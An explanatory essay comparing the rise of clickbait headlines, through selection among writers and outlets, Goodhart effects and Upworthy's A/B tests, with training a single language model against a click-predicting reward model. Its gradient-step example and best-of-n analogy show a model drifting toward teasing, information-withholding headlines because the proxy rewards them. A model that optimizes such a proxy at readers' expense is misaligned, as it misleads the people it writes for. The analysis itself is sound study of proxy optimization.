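# Clickbait drift: selection among headline writers compared with gradient training of one model

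## Clickbait drift and the explanations for it

Clickbait is a headline whose writer tries to win a click by withholding or overstating what the article contains. The word came into wide use in the mid-2000s, as Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues recount in *Click It or Leave It* (2026), and viral sites such as Upworthy made the style familiar in the early 2010s. Scott traces it to advertising in *You Won’t Believe What’s in this Paper!*, because advertising space is worth more on a page that more people open. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) covers some 40 million English-language news headlines over two decades and reports that many clickbait features became more common. Clickbait drift is this rise in the share of headlines with clickbait features.

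A click is a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure, such as whether an article is worth the reader's time. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse measure of the goal once people optimize for it. Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to raise a score, such as a prediction of which headline people will click. But a news industry contains many writers and outlets that come and go, while a developer adjusts a single model a little at a time. How far the history of headlines applies to trained models depends on what caused the headlines to change.

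### What counts as clickbait

| | Traditional | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt | Someone Calculated How Rich Harry Potter Was And The Answer is Surprising |
| Length | 6 words | 12 words |
| Verbs | none | three |
| What the reader must click to learn | the details | the main fact |

The Guardian ran the first headline. The second comes from a collection of headlines from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy, whose language Scott analyses. The Guardian headline gives the main point, so readers can decide whether to go on. The second mentions a surprising figure without giving it, so they have to click to find out what it is.

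Writers on clickbait call the information a headline withholds a curiosity gap, after George Loewenstein's 1994 account of curiosity as the deprivation people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. One common way to open the gap is forward reference, in which a word or phrase such as "this", "she" or "here's why" refers to something identified only in the article. *Click bait forward reference as lure in online news headlines* (Blom and Hansen, 2015) examined 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and linked recurrent forward reference to commercialization and a turn toward tabloid style. In Scott's explanation, a phrase like "the answer" prompts the reader to open a mental file, the headline puts little or nothing in it, and the reader expects the article to supply the rest.

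Clickbait headlines also tend to be long and conversational, with more pronouns, question words and verbs than the telegraphic style of print. Negative wording is included as a feature because studies of Upworthy's headline tests linked it, like length, to more clicks. Michaluk and colleagues add superlatives, numerals and attention-seeking punctuation. Nickl and colleagues point out that no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

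Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, define clickbait more narrowly, as deliberately leaving out part of the information to raise curiosity. They class exaggeration alone as sensationalism. A tabloid headline that tells the whole story of a celebrity's quarrel is therefore sensational but not clickbait. Whether an omission counts as clickbait also depends on context. They do not apply the label to a June 2020 tweet that a golfer had tested positive for coronavirus at a PGA Tour event, because the first such case was news even without the golfer's name. They do apply it to a November tweet that a Real Madrid player had tested positive, because matches were by then going ahead despite infections and the missing name was the fact that mattered.

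Their definition includes the word "deliberately", but they dropped that condition when labelling headlines because an annotator cannot see what a writer intended. The three annotators judged only whether a headline omitted information that was not obvious from context. Their agreement was 0.825 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 in earlier work with yes-or-no labels. Nickl and colleagues, who count pronouns and question words with software, do not measure intent either. The drift in their data is a change in wording, which may or may not have been intended.

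### Three routes to the drift

The first explanation that comes to mind is deliberate optimization, in which a person or organisation chooses wording because they expect it to raise the metric. Scott quotes a theory of this kind that Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley held in 2012, that a good headline for social media should tell people enough to make them curious but not enough to satisfy them.

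A writer can learn by trial and error without a theory of what works. The writer tries a question in a headline, sees the click count go up and uses questions more often from then on, perhaps without noticing the habit.

Market selection can shift the mix of headlines toward clickbait even if no writer changes how they write. Headlines, writers and outlets that get many clicks survive, grow or find imitators, whatever anyone intended. An editor keeps the better performer of two headlines, and other writers copy it. Freelancers whose stories draw traffic get more commissions, and those who fail to draw traffic leave the trade. An outlet with a clickable house style earns more from advertising, hires more people and produces a larger share of all headlines.

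How sharply these routes differ depends on whether one looks at headlines or writers. A writer who learns by trial and error is selecting among her own headlines, because she models later ones on those that drew clicks. A writer who deliberately optimizes but understands readers poorly adds little more than variety, and the headlines are then selected by clicks. The routes should still be distinguishable in writers' records. If writers optimize or learn, each person's headlines should change over a career. If the market selects among writers, each person's style can stay fixed while the more clickable writers produce a growing share of the output.

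Nickl and colleagues allow for both conscious and unconscious routes. Journalists may notice in tests that a feature draws clicks. Headlines that many people see also become models for later ones, a process of cultural selection that requires no insight from the writers. Nickl and colleagues write that they can only speculate about the underlying causes. In the study's press release, Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, however, Nickl attributes the changes to cultural selection and denies that they result from individual editorial decisions. Yearly word counts cannot support so firm a conclusion, because they do not show which writers changed and which merely remained. Some possible causes do not involve any response to clicks. Writers may copy one another at random, which students of cultural evolution call drift in a stricter sense, and the web removed the printed page's limit on length.

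### Selection without anyone maximizing

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) explained how a market could produce this kind of change without intent. He argued that managers cannot simply choose the action that maximizes profit, as the textbook picture assumes, because under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. An economist can still predict that firms that make a profit will survive and firms that make losses will disappear, whether the results came from reasoning or luck.

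In his illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker could easily assume they had planned well. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed course. A social media platform could have the same effect on outlets with fixed styles by changing its ranking rule.

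In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman says that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower relative costs, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up using less labour. Alchian described motivation and foresight as sufficient for this result but not necessary. By the same argument, interviews in which every editor denied writing for clicks would not rule out selection for clicks. Even if editors admitted to it, the interviews would not establish how much of the drift their intentions caused.

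A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so the survivor is the best of those that were tried and may be far from the best possible. Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian illustrated this with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs and each pair stops when the players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An outlet that has used teasing headlines for a decade may also have survived by chance, and nobody can judge how likely that is without knowing how many similar outlets started and failed.

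Selection can shift a population over time only if certain conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the list in Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) perhaps the most commonly cited summary of them. Individuals must differ (variation), different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (inheritance). In Alchian's economic version, innovation replaces mutation, positive profit replaces natural selection, and imitation replaces heredity. Imitation also supplies some of the variety, because people who copy a rival imperfectly may produce something new by accident.

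Inheritance is the condition most easily overlooked for headlines. If an editor picks the winner of a test each day but the drafts stay similar, the average published headline jumps when testing begins and then stays put. Continued drift requires winners to influence later drafts, as when writers reuse the phrasing or new recruits absorb the house style. The economist Sidney Winter criticised Alchian on this point, arguing that if success does not come from a conscious practice, it is unclear what rival firms could learn from it. Headlines are an easier case than business methods, since anyone can copy the form of a successful headline without understanding why it worked.

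Smaldino and McElreath studied a close parallel in science by simulating competing laboratories in *The natural selection of bad science*. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarises their central finding, which is that incentives to publish more can lower the quality of research, whatever individual researchers intend. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, the process requires only a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and an exploitable metric that correlates with getting through it, assuming that successful people pass on their methods. A newsroom that hired on traffic would meet that description if the less informative style drew more traffic. These models show that selection can degrade a practice even when nobody acts strategically, but finding out how much it did so among journalists would take evidence from newsrooms.

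Learning by one person has stricter requirements. Alchian argued that trial and error converges on the best option only if the person can tell success from failure and each step toward that option is an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of one rock, but it might have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. Click counts only partly help a headline writer tell success from failure, because the story and the day change along with the headline. An A/B test removes that confusion by showing different versions to random groups of readers and comparing the results.

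### Training one model on a score

Developers who train a language model on a score also raise that score in small steps. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. This makes it a policy, which gives a probability distribution over outputs y, such as headlines, for each input x, such as an article. The model's parameters θ, a long list of numbers, determine those probabilities.

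To train the policy for clicks, developers need a score for every headline it produces, and waiting for real readers each time is slow. They can instead train a reward model, a second model that takes the article x and the headline y and predicts how likely people are to click. This prediction, r(x, y), serves as the score. In other applications, reward models predict which output people will prefer.

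Training repeats a short cycle. The policy generates headlines, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes θ slightly so that high-scoring headlines become more probable. The gradient is the direction in which the expected score J rises fastest, and one gradient step is

new θ = old θ + η × (gradient of J at the old θ),

where η is a small step size. Take a toy policy with a single parameter, which can write a plain or a teasing headline for the same article. Let p be the probability of the teasing one, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let the reward model predict 3 clicks per hundred showings for the tease and 2 for the plain version. Then J = 3p + 2(1 − p), and its slope is p(1 − p) × (3 − 2). At p = 10 percent the slope is 0.09. A step with η = 0.1 raises θ by 0.009 and p to about 10.08 percent. After about 1,200 such steps p reaches 99 percent. No headline writer has lost a job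 or had an idea about readers along the way, and the calculation would be the same if the reward model's prediction were wrong.

### Three quantities behind a click

People who argue about clickbait often confuse three quantities. The measured click-through rate (CTR) is a headline's clicks divided by its showings in a particular test. The true CTR is the rate the headline would settle at if the outlet kept showing it to the same kind of reader indefinitely. The value to the reader is what she gets from the article for the time she spends on it.

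A larger test measures the click rate more accurately, but it doesn't bring that rate closer to the value. Mordecki and colleagues warn that a curiosity gap can lead people to spend time and attention on topics that do not interest them. In a study that Scott cites, readers expressed negative views of clickbait but were still interested in clicking. Engaging News Project's *Clickbait headlines* reports that question headlines produced more negative attitudes toward the headline, and lower expectations of the story, than traditional headlines. These attitudes are closer to the reader's judgement than a click is, but like clicks, they come before the reader has read the article.

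*Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* found that clickbait features alone are not enough to predict how effective a headline is. A rise in pronouns and question words is therefore not a direct measure of a rise in clicks, let alone of a fall in value. A reward model adds another source of error, because the policy's score is a predicted click rate and the prediction has its own errors.

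### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimizer's intended goal. They call the optimizer the regulator, the goal G, and the proxy, or metric, M. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps only states of the world where M exceeds some threshold. They distinguish four effects, which often occur together, and how these apply to real cases is open to dispute.

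The regressional effect arises because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The model is

M = G + noise.

Let G be a headline's true CTR and M its measured CTR. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then the best estimate of the true rate lies only part of the way from the average to the measured rate. The fraction is the shrinkage factor

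Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

Suppose that headlines have an average click rate of 2 percent, that their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and that each is shown about 2,200 times in a test, which adds noise of about the same size. An editor should then expect only half of a headline's measured lead over the average to last, so a headline that measured 2.9 percent should settle near 2.45. With four times as many showings, the expected share rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 2.72. The winner is still the best choice, but the editor would be wrong to take its measured rate as its true rate. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

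The extremal effect occurs when selection carries the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. One form is model insufficiency, in which the regulator relies on a simplified rule that fits ordinary cases:

M = G(s) + G′(s).

Here s is a state of the world and G′ is the error of the simplification, which is small where the regulator learned the rule and larger elsewhere. For example, an editor might have data on headlines of six to fourteen words, find that each extra word goes with a few more clicks, and fit a straight line. If he then commissions forty-word headlines, a curve in the relationship that was too slight to notice in his data will determine how many clicks they get.

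The other form is a change of regime. The rule was correct as far as it went, and a different process operates beyond some point a:

G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a.

Let G now be the value to the reader, measured on a scale comparable with the click rate. Among ordinary headlines, the more clickable ones may well lead to better articles. Above a certain click rate, perhaps only misleading headlines remain, and the value to the reader, y, is far below the click rate, x.

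An editor can run into both of these effects just by choosing among existing headlines. The causal effect requires the regulator to intervene in a way that breaks the path between proxy and goal. In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric M to a chosen value and leaves the goal G unchanged. A teacher who alters test scores adds nothing to what the pupils know, and a publisher who runs a program to click on the site's own headlines adds nothing to what readers get from the articles. Rewriting the headline of an unchanged article is a subtler case. If good articles tend to suggest inviting headlines, and inviting headlines draw clicks, then the headline connects the goal to the metric, and an editor who sets it without regard to the article breaks that connection. Manheim and Garrabrant list this pattern separately, as intermediary intervention.

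The adversarial effect involves a second agent with a goal of its own. Campbell's law, one version of it, is the warning that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. Let a platform select posts by click rate as a sign of what interests its users, and let an outlet want advertising income:

M(platform) = G(platform) + X

M(outlet) = G(outlet) × X

X is anything that raises clicks without raising interest, such as a teasing phrase. The outlet knows the platform's metric and puts forward posts that score high on the outlet's own metric. If X averages zero and is independent of income, M(outlet) is uncorrelated with the outlet's income across all possible posts. Among the posts that the platform selects, X is mostly positive, so M(outlet) and income become correlated, and the platform's selection serves the outlet.

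In the cobra effect the regulator supplies the motive. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, where British officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The regulator's incentive adds the metric to what the agent already wanted:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M(regulator).

The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. A publisher who pays by the click is in the regulator's position, and a writer who learns to get more clicks by leaving out the footballer's name has found such a cause.

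These definitions differ in how much intent they require. Manheim and Garrabrant refer to the optimizer's intended goal, so a proxy can fail only if someone has a goal. Yet a footnote of theirs counts evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure, and the regressional and extremal effects require only such pressure. The causal effect requires someone to intervene, and the adversarial effect requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. A writer who picked up a habit from click counts without knowing why is hard to place under either the causal or the adversarial effect. If a news industry can fill with teasing headlines the way Alchian's one good road fills with travellers, does the Goodhart label depend on whether anyone intended the drift?

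## Forty million headlines and how much selection could explain

Whether selection could have filled the news with teasing headlines depends on how fast the change came and where in the industry it happened. If readers and advertising moved from sober outlets to clickable ones, the average headline could change even if every outlet kept its own style. If the sober outlets' headlines changed as well, something must have happened inside those outlets. The headlines Nickl and colleagues collected make it possible to distinguish these cases, at least in part.

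### The headlines and two benchmarks

About 9 million of the headlines come from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia. They cover the years since 2000, when newspapers were moving online. The other 30 million come from the News on the Web corpus (NOW), a collection of news text from 20 countries that starts in 2010. Its compilers add new articles daily, which they find through Google News.

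The New York Times and The Guardian offer official interfaces that give a complete record of what each paper published. NOW gives no such record for any outlet, and its compilers drew heavily on some outlets in one year and not at all in another. Nickl and colleagues removed the NOW headlines that were cut off and any from the four outlets they already had, which left almost 20 million. They also made a stricter version limited to outlets with at least 500 headlines in every year since 2010. They worried about the ABC headlines, which lack capitals and punctuation and may be fragments of web addresses. Some later ABC articles now carry a different headline online, perhaps because an editor swapped in one that performed better.

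A program counted the words in each headline and recorded whether it contained a verb, a pronoun or a wh-word such as "how" or "why". A parser, which analyses grammatical structure, determined whether the headline was a full sentence or a noun phrase, as in "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". Another program labelled headlines as positive or negative, and the researchers treated any label with a confidence score of 0.9 or lower as neutral.

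For comparison, they ran the same measurements on two other sets of titles. The first was Upworthy headlines from 2013 to 2015, which represented the most typical clickbait. The second was about 2.3 million titles from arXiv, a repository of preprints, which are scientific papers posted online before peer review. Preprint titles also have to describe what a text is about, but they almost never contain pronouns or wh-words.

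### What changed and what the data cannot settle

Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, which would add up to about five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns and wh-words became more common in both collections. Noun phrases, which made up roughly half of all New York Times headlines in 2000, became rarer. Headlines became more negative and less positive, while preprint titles moved in the opposite direction. On many of the measures, news headlines started out closer to preprint titles and became more like Upworthy headlines.

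Length alone does not produce the other features, although a longer headline has more room for a pronoun. Nickl and colleagues chose not to correct for length statistically, because length and wording influence each other. An editor who decides to write a full sentence adds a verb and usually a few other words. They instead compared headlines of equal length and found that even very short Upworthy headlines usually contain a verb, while long preprint titles can lack verbs, pronouns and wh-words. The trends are still not separate pieces of evidence, because a single decision to write headlines as people talk would move most of them at once.

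The trends looked much the same in outlets of higher and lower quality. Nickl and colleagues compared outlets near the political centre, using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that scores American news sources for reliability and political leaning. The higher group included the Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera, and the lower group included the Daily Mail and the New York Post. The researchers left out the two least reliable of Ad Fontes's four reliability bands, so the comparison is between good and middling outlets. Political leaning made more difference than quality, as full-sentence and negative headlines increased more in right-leaning outlets than elsewhere.

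All of these results describe wording by year. Nickl and colleagues point out that the calendar year is a proxy for everything that changed along with it, from the price of publishing to how quickly readers' attention moves on, rather than a cause itself. They lacked the measurements to separate these influences, which may also include a general shift toward more informal written English.

Nickl and colleagues mention two facts that cast doubt on reading the growth in headline length as a response to clicks. In *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment*, journalists who rewrote headlines for an online audience made them longer, although length had no effect on the click-through rate in that study. When the market for English novels expanded in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, titles became shorter. Nickl and colleagues suggest that a book title has to be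 memorable and an online headline does not. That may be right, but an explanation that fits both longer and shorter titles under competition gets little support from either trend.

They also raise the possibility of random copying. Suppose a fifth of a thousand writers use question headlines, and every year each writer adopts the habit of a colleague picked at random. The share of question headlines then typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points a year, up or down. If all of them copy from the same twenty writers who are prominent that year, the typical move is about 9 points. Chance can therefore change a style a lot when a few people set the fashion. But random copying doesn't favor any direction, so separate groups of writers should develop different styles. Nickl and colleagues found headlines changing in the same direction at outlets in several countries over many years, and they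 consider it reasonable to assume that headlines were adapting to the web. Pure chance looks unlikely, but a shared fashion is harder to rule out, because writers in London, New York and Delhi read the same sites and are not separate groups.

### Splitting the change

A rise in the overall share of clickbait can come from outlets changing their style or from clickable outlets producing more of the headlines. Let s be an outlet's share of all headlines and c the share of its own headlines that are clickbait. The overall share is the sum of s × c over all outlets, and any change in it splits exactly into two sums:

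total change = sum of (change in s × average c) + sum of (average s × change in c),

where "average" means the midpoint between the first and the last value. The first sum is the between-outlet part and the second is the within-outlet part. The following numbers are invented.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all headlines | 60% → 45% | 40% → 55% | 100% |
| Clickbait among its own headlines | 10% → 15% | 40% → 45% | 22% → 31.5% |
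| Between-outlet part, in points | −15% × 12.5 = −1.875... | 15% × 42.5 = 6.375 | 4.5 |
| Within-outlet part, in points | 52.5% × 5 = 2.625 | 47.5% × 5 = 2.375 | 5 |

Of the total rise of 9.5 points, 4.5 came from the teasing outlet growing relative to the sober one, and 5 came from both outlets becoming more teasing. The 4.5 points would include the effect of market selection among outlets, but also that of growth unrelated to headlines, such as when an investor pays for a larger staff.

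The within-outlet part covers every change inside an outlet, and the same arithmetic applies to writers as to outlets. Suppose half of outlet A's writers used clickbait in 5 percent of their headlines and the other half in 15 percent, for 10 percent overall. If the first half left and the editor hired people like the second half, the outlet would reach 15 percent without any writer changing their habits. A within-outlet rise is therefore compatible with strong selection among writers.

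### Drift in outlets that stayed

The New York Times is a single outlet, so any change in its headlines belongs entirely to the within-outlet part. Nickl and colleagues found the general pattern there, with longer headlines, more verbs and pronouns, and far fewer noun phrases. The same trends appeared across the newspaper's sections, from world news to sports. So neither the replacement of some outlets by others nor a shift toward certain kinds of article, such as opinion or lifestyle pieces, can fully explain the drift.

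A changing mix of outlets can badly distort trends in headline style. In NOW as a whole, full-sentence headlines became more common until 2018 and then less common. When Nickl and colleagues kept only the outlets that NOW had sampled consistently, the decline disappeared and the share of full-sentence headlines rose clearly. They suspect that the decline came from the sampling.

The invented outlets can produce the same illusion. Suppose both add 3 more points, so A goes from 15 to 18 percent clickbait and B from 45 to 48, while B's share of the headlines falls from 55 to 40 percent. The overall share of clickbait then drops from 31.5 to 30 percent, even though it rose at both outlets. In a real market, such a drop would at least give some evidence about which outlets were growing, but in NOW it may only reflect which pages Google News listed and the compilers picked up. The between-outlet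 part therefore cannot be read directly from NOW's totals, and its true size over these twenty years is still unknown.

Restricting the analysis to consistently sampled outlets keeps outlets from entering or leaving the sample, but the mix of headlines can still change. One outlet could go from 500 headlines a year to 50,000 and shift the average toward its own. The sample also includes only outlets that survived. If sober outlets tended to close after 2010, the ones that remain may be those that adapted.

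Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, addressed the problem more directly for one feature, negativity. They used a language model to label 23 million headlines published between 2000 and 2019 by 47 outlets popular in the United States. The model agreed with human labels on 75 percent of a test sample, and the human raters agreed with one another on 80 percent. Headlines became more negative, and the trend was steeper after 2010. The later years contained more outlets, including some that did not exist in 2000, so Rozado and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12.5 million headlines from the 18 outlets with headlines available for the whole period, and found that negativity increased there too.

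Among right-leaning outlets, the trend was milder in the fixed set than in the full one, which suggests a between-outlet effect. Newcomers such as Breitbart may therefore account for part of what looked like a change of tone on the right. However, negativity is only one of the features in question, and a negative headline can still be informative.

### Old writers and new ones

In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) tried to separate turnover among novelists from change within individual novelists. They examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and asked whether a book's features follow its publication year or its author's birth year. Publication year should predict better if authors keep up with the times, and birth year should if they form their habits early and keep them. Birth year accounted for 54.7 percent of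 the variation that time could explain. Authors also changed over their careers, but much less as they got older.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* reaches a similar answer by a different method. It applies a decomposition from evolutionary ecology, based on the Price equation, to the topics of more than 23,000 English-language books. The decomposition splits each change in topics into the effects of new authors arriving, old authors retiring and individual authors changing what they write about. Arrivals and retirements together had a larger effect than individual change, and arrivals had nearly twice the effect of retirements. The paper uses simulations to trace the difference between arrivals and retirements to the unequal lengths of authors' careers.

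By analogy with novelists, a newspaper could change its headlines a good deal by hiring. The analogy is loose, since a novelist develops a personal style over decades, while a headline writer follows a house style and can see yesterday's click counts. Turnover can also change headlines without selection for clicks, since a recruit who grew up with text messages may write chatty headlines even if clicks played no part in the hiring.

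### A simulation without intent

Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of competing laboratories, *The natural selection of bad science*, shows that such a process can work even if nobody tries to raise the metric. The model has 100 laboratories, all assumed to be entirely honest. Each has an effort, e, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods, and a power, W, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis. In the runs most relevant here, power stays at 0.8 and every laboratory starts with an effort of 75.

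At each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e),

so careful laboratories start fewer studies. One hypothesis in ten is true. A study of a false hypothesis still gives a positive result with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e),

which falls as effort increases. In the simplest version, journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. These rules are enough to work out how laboratories with different levels of effort would fare.

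| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Publications per 100 steps | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again and creates a new laboratory from the one with the greatest accumulated success from publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's level of effort, but one time in a hundred the value shifts slightly, as often up as down. No laboratory changes its own methods or looks at what earns publications.

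*The natural selection of bad science* simulated this for a million steps and averaged 50 runs. Effort fell to a low level, so false discoveries rose. Letting laboratories check one another's findings slowed the fall in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were checks and the penalty for a failed check was 100 times the reward for the original publication. Some careless laboratories were lucky enough not to be caught, and these included the most successful laboratories of all.

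The result has held up well. For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, a programmer rebuilt the model in another language from its written description, and the final values in the simplest runs came within 1 percent of the originals. The rebuild also exposed a coding error in one set of the original runs, in which laboratories could evolve how often they checked earlier findings. With the error fixed, checks made up nearly all research after about 730,000 steps, because careless checks were easy to publish, and careless new research won out only later. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in *Correction to: ‘The natural selection of bad science’* but did not change their conclusions. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* uses a later version of the model and includes runs with weaker selection, where every laboratory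 could have successors in proportion to its publications, and the outcome in those runs was only slightly less dramatic.

The simulation could be adapted to headlines by replacing laboratories with writers, publications with clicks, and effort with how much a headline tells the reader. Even for science, the evidence for this kind of decay is weaker than the simulation might suggest. Across 44 reviews of published research between 1960 and 2011, the average statistical power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not increase. This is consistent with a system that fails to reward rigour, but it shows only that bad methods persisted, whereas in the simulation they get worse.

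The simulation also doesn't give a realistic speed. A laboratory lasts about 100 steps, so a million steps amount to 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. The process is slow partly because all laboratories start out alike and selection depends on rare, small changes. Headline writers, by contrast, already differed from one another in 2000.

### How fast could selection among writers work?

A formula from animal and plant breeding gives a rough answer when variety already exists. Suppose an industry drops the tenth of its writers with the fewest clicks every year. Suppose too that writers' clickbait shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with their clicks. The yearly change in the average is

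change = selection intensity × correlation × spread.

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the survivors' average click performance exceeds the old average. If click performance follows a bell curve, removing the bottom tenth raises the average by 0.195 standard deviations. The result is 0.195 × 0.5 × 10, or about 1 point a year, if newcomers resemble the survivors.

Over twenty years this would add nearly 20 points, taking the clickbait share from 20 to almost 40 percent. But selection reduces the differences among writers that it depends on. If newcomers only reproduced the survivors' range of styles, the spread would shrink by about 4 percent a year and the twenty-year gain would be nearer 14 points. If newcomers instead arrived with the average style of 2000, each intake would undo part of the previous year's change, and the rise would level off about 9 points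 above the start. The assumed numbers also favor a large effect, because a writer's clicks depend on the subject and on where the article appears, and editors keep or dismiss people for many reasons besides traffic. Dropping the bottom third of writers every year would speed up the rise to about 2.7 points a year.

Writers' average headline lengths would need a standard deviation of about 2.6 words for selection, at the same intensity and correlation, to match the measured growth of a quarter of a word a year. Headlines in the collection of Rozado and colleagues averaged 9.4 words, so roughly one writer in six would have to average fewer than 7 words and another one in six more than 12. Writers at a single newspaper probably differ less than that. Selection among writers may have contributed to the growth, but it is unlikely to have produced most of it unless newsrooms replaced people much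 faster than the example assumes.

The Upworthy style spread even faster. Peter Koechley's theory of the half-satisfying headline dates from 2012. By 2013, according to Nickl and colleagues, Upworthy's posts were flooding Facebook's news feed, which then favoured posts with many clicks. Michaluk and colleagues recount how the style later spread across mainstream outlets. At 1 point a year, the effect of replacing writers would barely have been noticeable by then.

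The flood required few writers to change or lose their jobs, because a ranking rule can show one outlet's headlines to millions of people within days. Measuring the drift in the headlines people saw, rather than those outlets produced, could therefore give a much larger between-outlet part. The later spread to other outlets more likely came through copying or deliberate adoption. The formula above allows only one round of selection a year because it assumes selection works by replacing people, whereas a writer who imitates yesterday's most-read headline completes a round in a day.

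## Upworthy and the testing of headlines

Upworthy put its stories through a round of selection within hours. Its writers looked for videos and articles elsewhere on the web that they thought deserved a larger audience and gave them new headlines. In an early success, the founders took a video whose plain caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family, and retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". It drew 17 million views, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025).

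### From drafts to a winner

American Journalism Review reported in 2014 that Upworthy's writers drafted up to 25 headlines for each story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors then chose the most promising ones to test.

In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the remaining steps from the company's records and interviews with seven current and former employees. Editors combined headlines with images, and sometimes a short text, into "packages", usually four or five per test. The website showed each visitor one of the packages at random, next to or below the article they had come to read. It ran only one test at a time. A dashboard displayed how often each package had been shown and clicked, and editors stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They could then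 publish the winner across the site or write new packages and test again. They sometimes published a package that had not scored best.

Upworthy thus combined deliberate optimization with selection by readers. The writers tried to imagine the most influential package, without including a plain headline as a control, and readers could choose only among these attempts. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, four headlines advertised a story about a little girl and five cartoons. "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" won with a click-through rate of 1.10 percent, and the last-placed headline got 0.66 percent. None of the four told readers what question the girl had answered, so a teasing headline would win whichever one readers preferred. Best-of-n selection in language models has the same two stages: a model writes the candidates, and the one with the highest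 score is selected.

### The archive and a fault in the tests

The archive that Matias and colleagues released covers every test from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015. It contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages, which the website showed about 538 million times. The company's system held another 78,232 packages that were never tested. Including those, there were about seven packages per test, so either most of the 25 drafts never entered the system or writers often stopped well short of 25.

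Many of the tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 were probably not randomized correctly. Matias and colleagues believe that a web cache, which stores copies of busy pages, served only one package at a time, so people who saw different headlines would also have visited at different times. In a formal correction, they estimate that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 percent. They rechecked six published studies with the authors and found no result materially changed, according to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*.

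Upworthy's editors had no such second look. The faulty months include November 2013, when the site drew 80 million visitors. At the height of Upworthy's influence, some of its headlines may have won their tests because of the time of day when people saw them.

### Which wording won

Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 tests with at least two different headlines for the same story. They counted positive and negative words and estimated how each was related to clicks, adjusting for headline length, headline complexity and differences between stories. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, one more negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and one more positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so a negative word would take the average headline from 1.39 clicks per hundred showings to about 1.42. Words of sadness raised the click rate, words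 of fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and words of anger had no clear effect.

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. The headlines in each pair had competed in one test with the same image. They estimate that if only one headline in a pair contains a word such as "I" or "my", it has a 56 percent chance of being the better one, other features being equal. The chance is 55 percent for words such as "she" or "his", 54 percent for a negative word and 46 percent for "we" or "our". Longer headlines did slightly better. Positive words had no significant effect in this analysis, so the finding that they reduce clicks is less secure than the one about negative words.

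Upworthy's readers thus favoured longer headlines, negativity and most pronouns, so selection by clicks would have pushed headlines in the direction of the drift that Nickl and colleagues measured. However, each feature had only a weak effect, and readers elsewhere did not always respond in the same way. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) found no advantage for longer headlines in the tests it analysed from The Washington Post.

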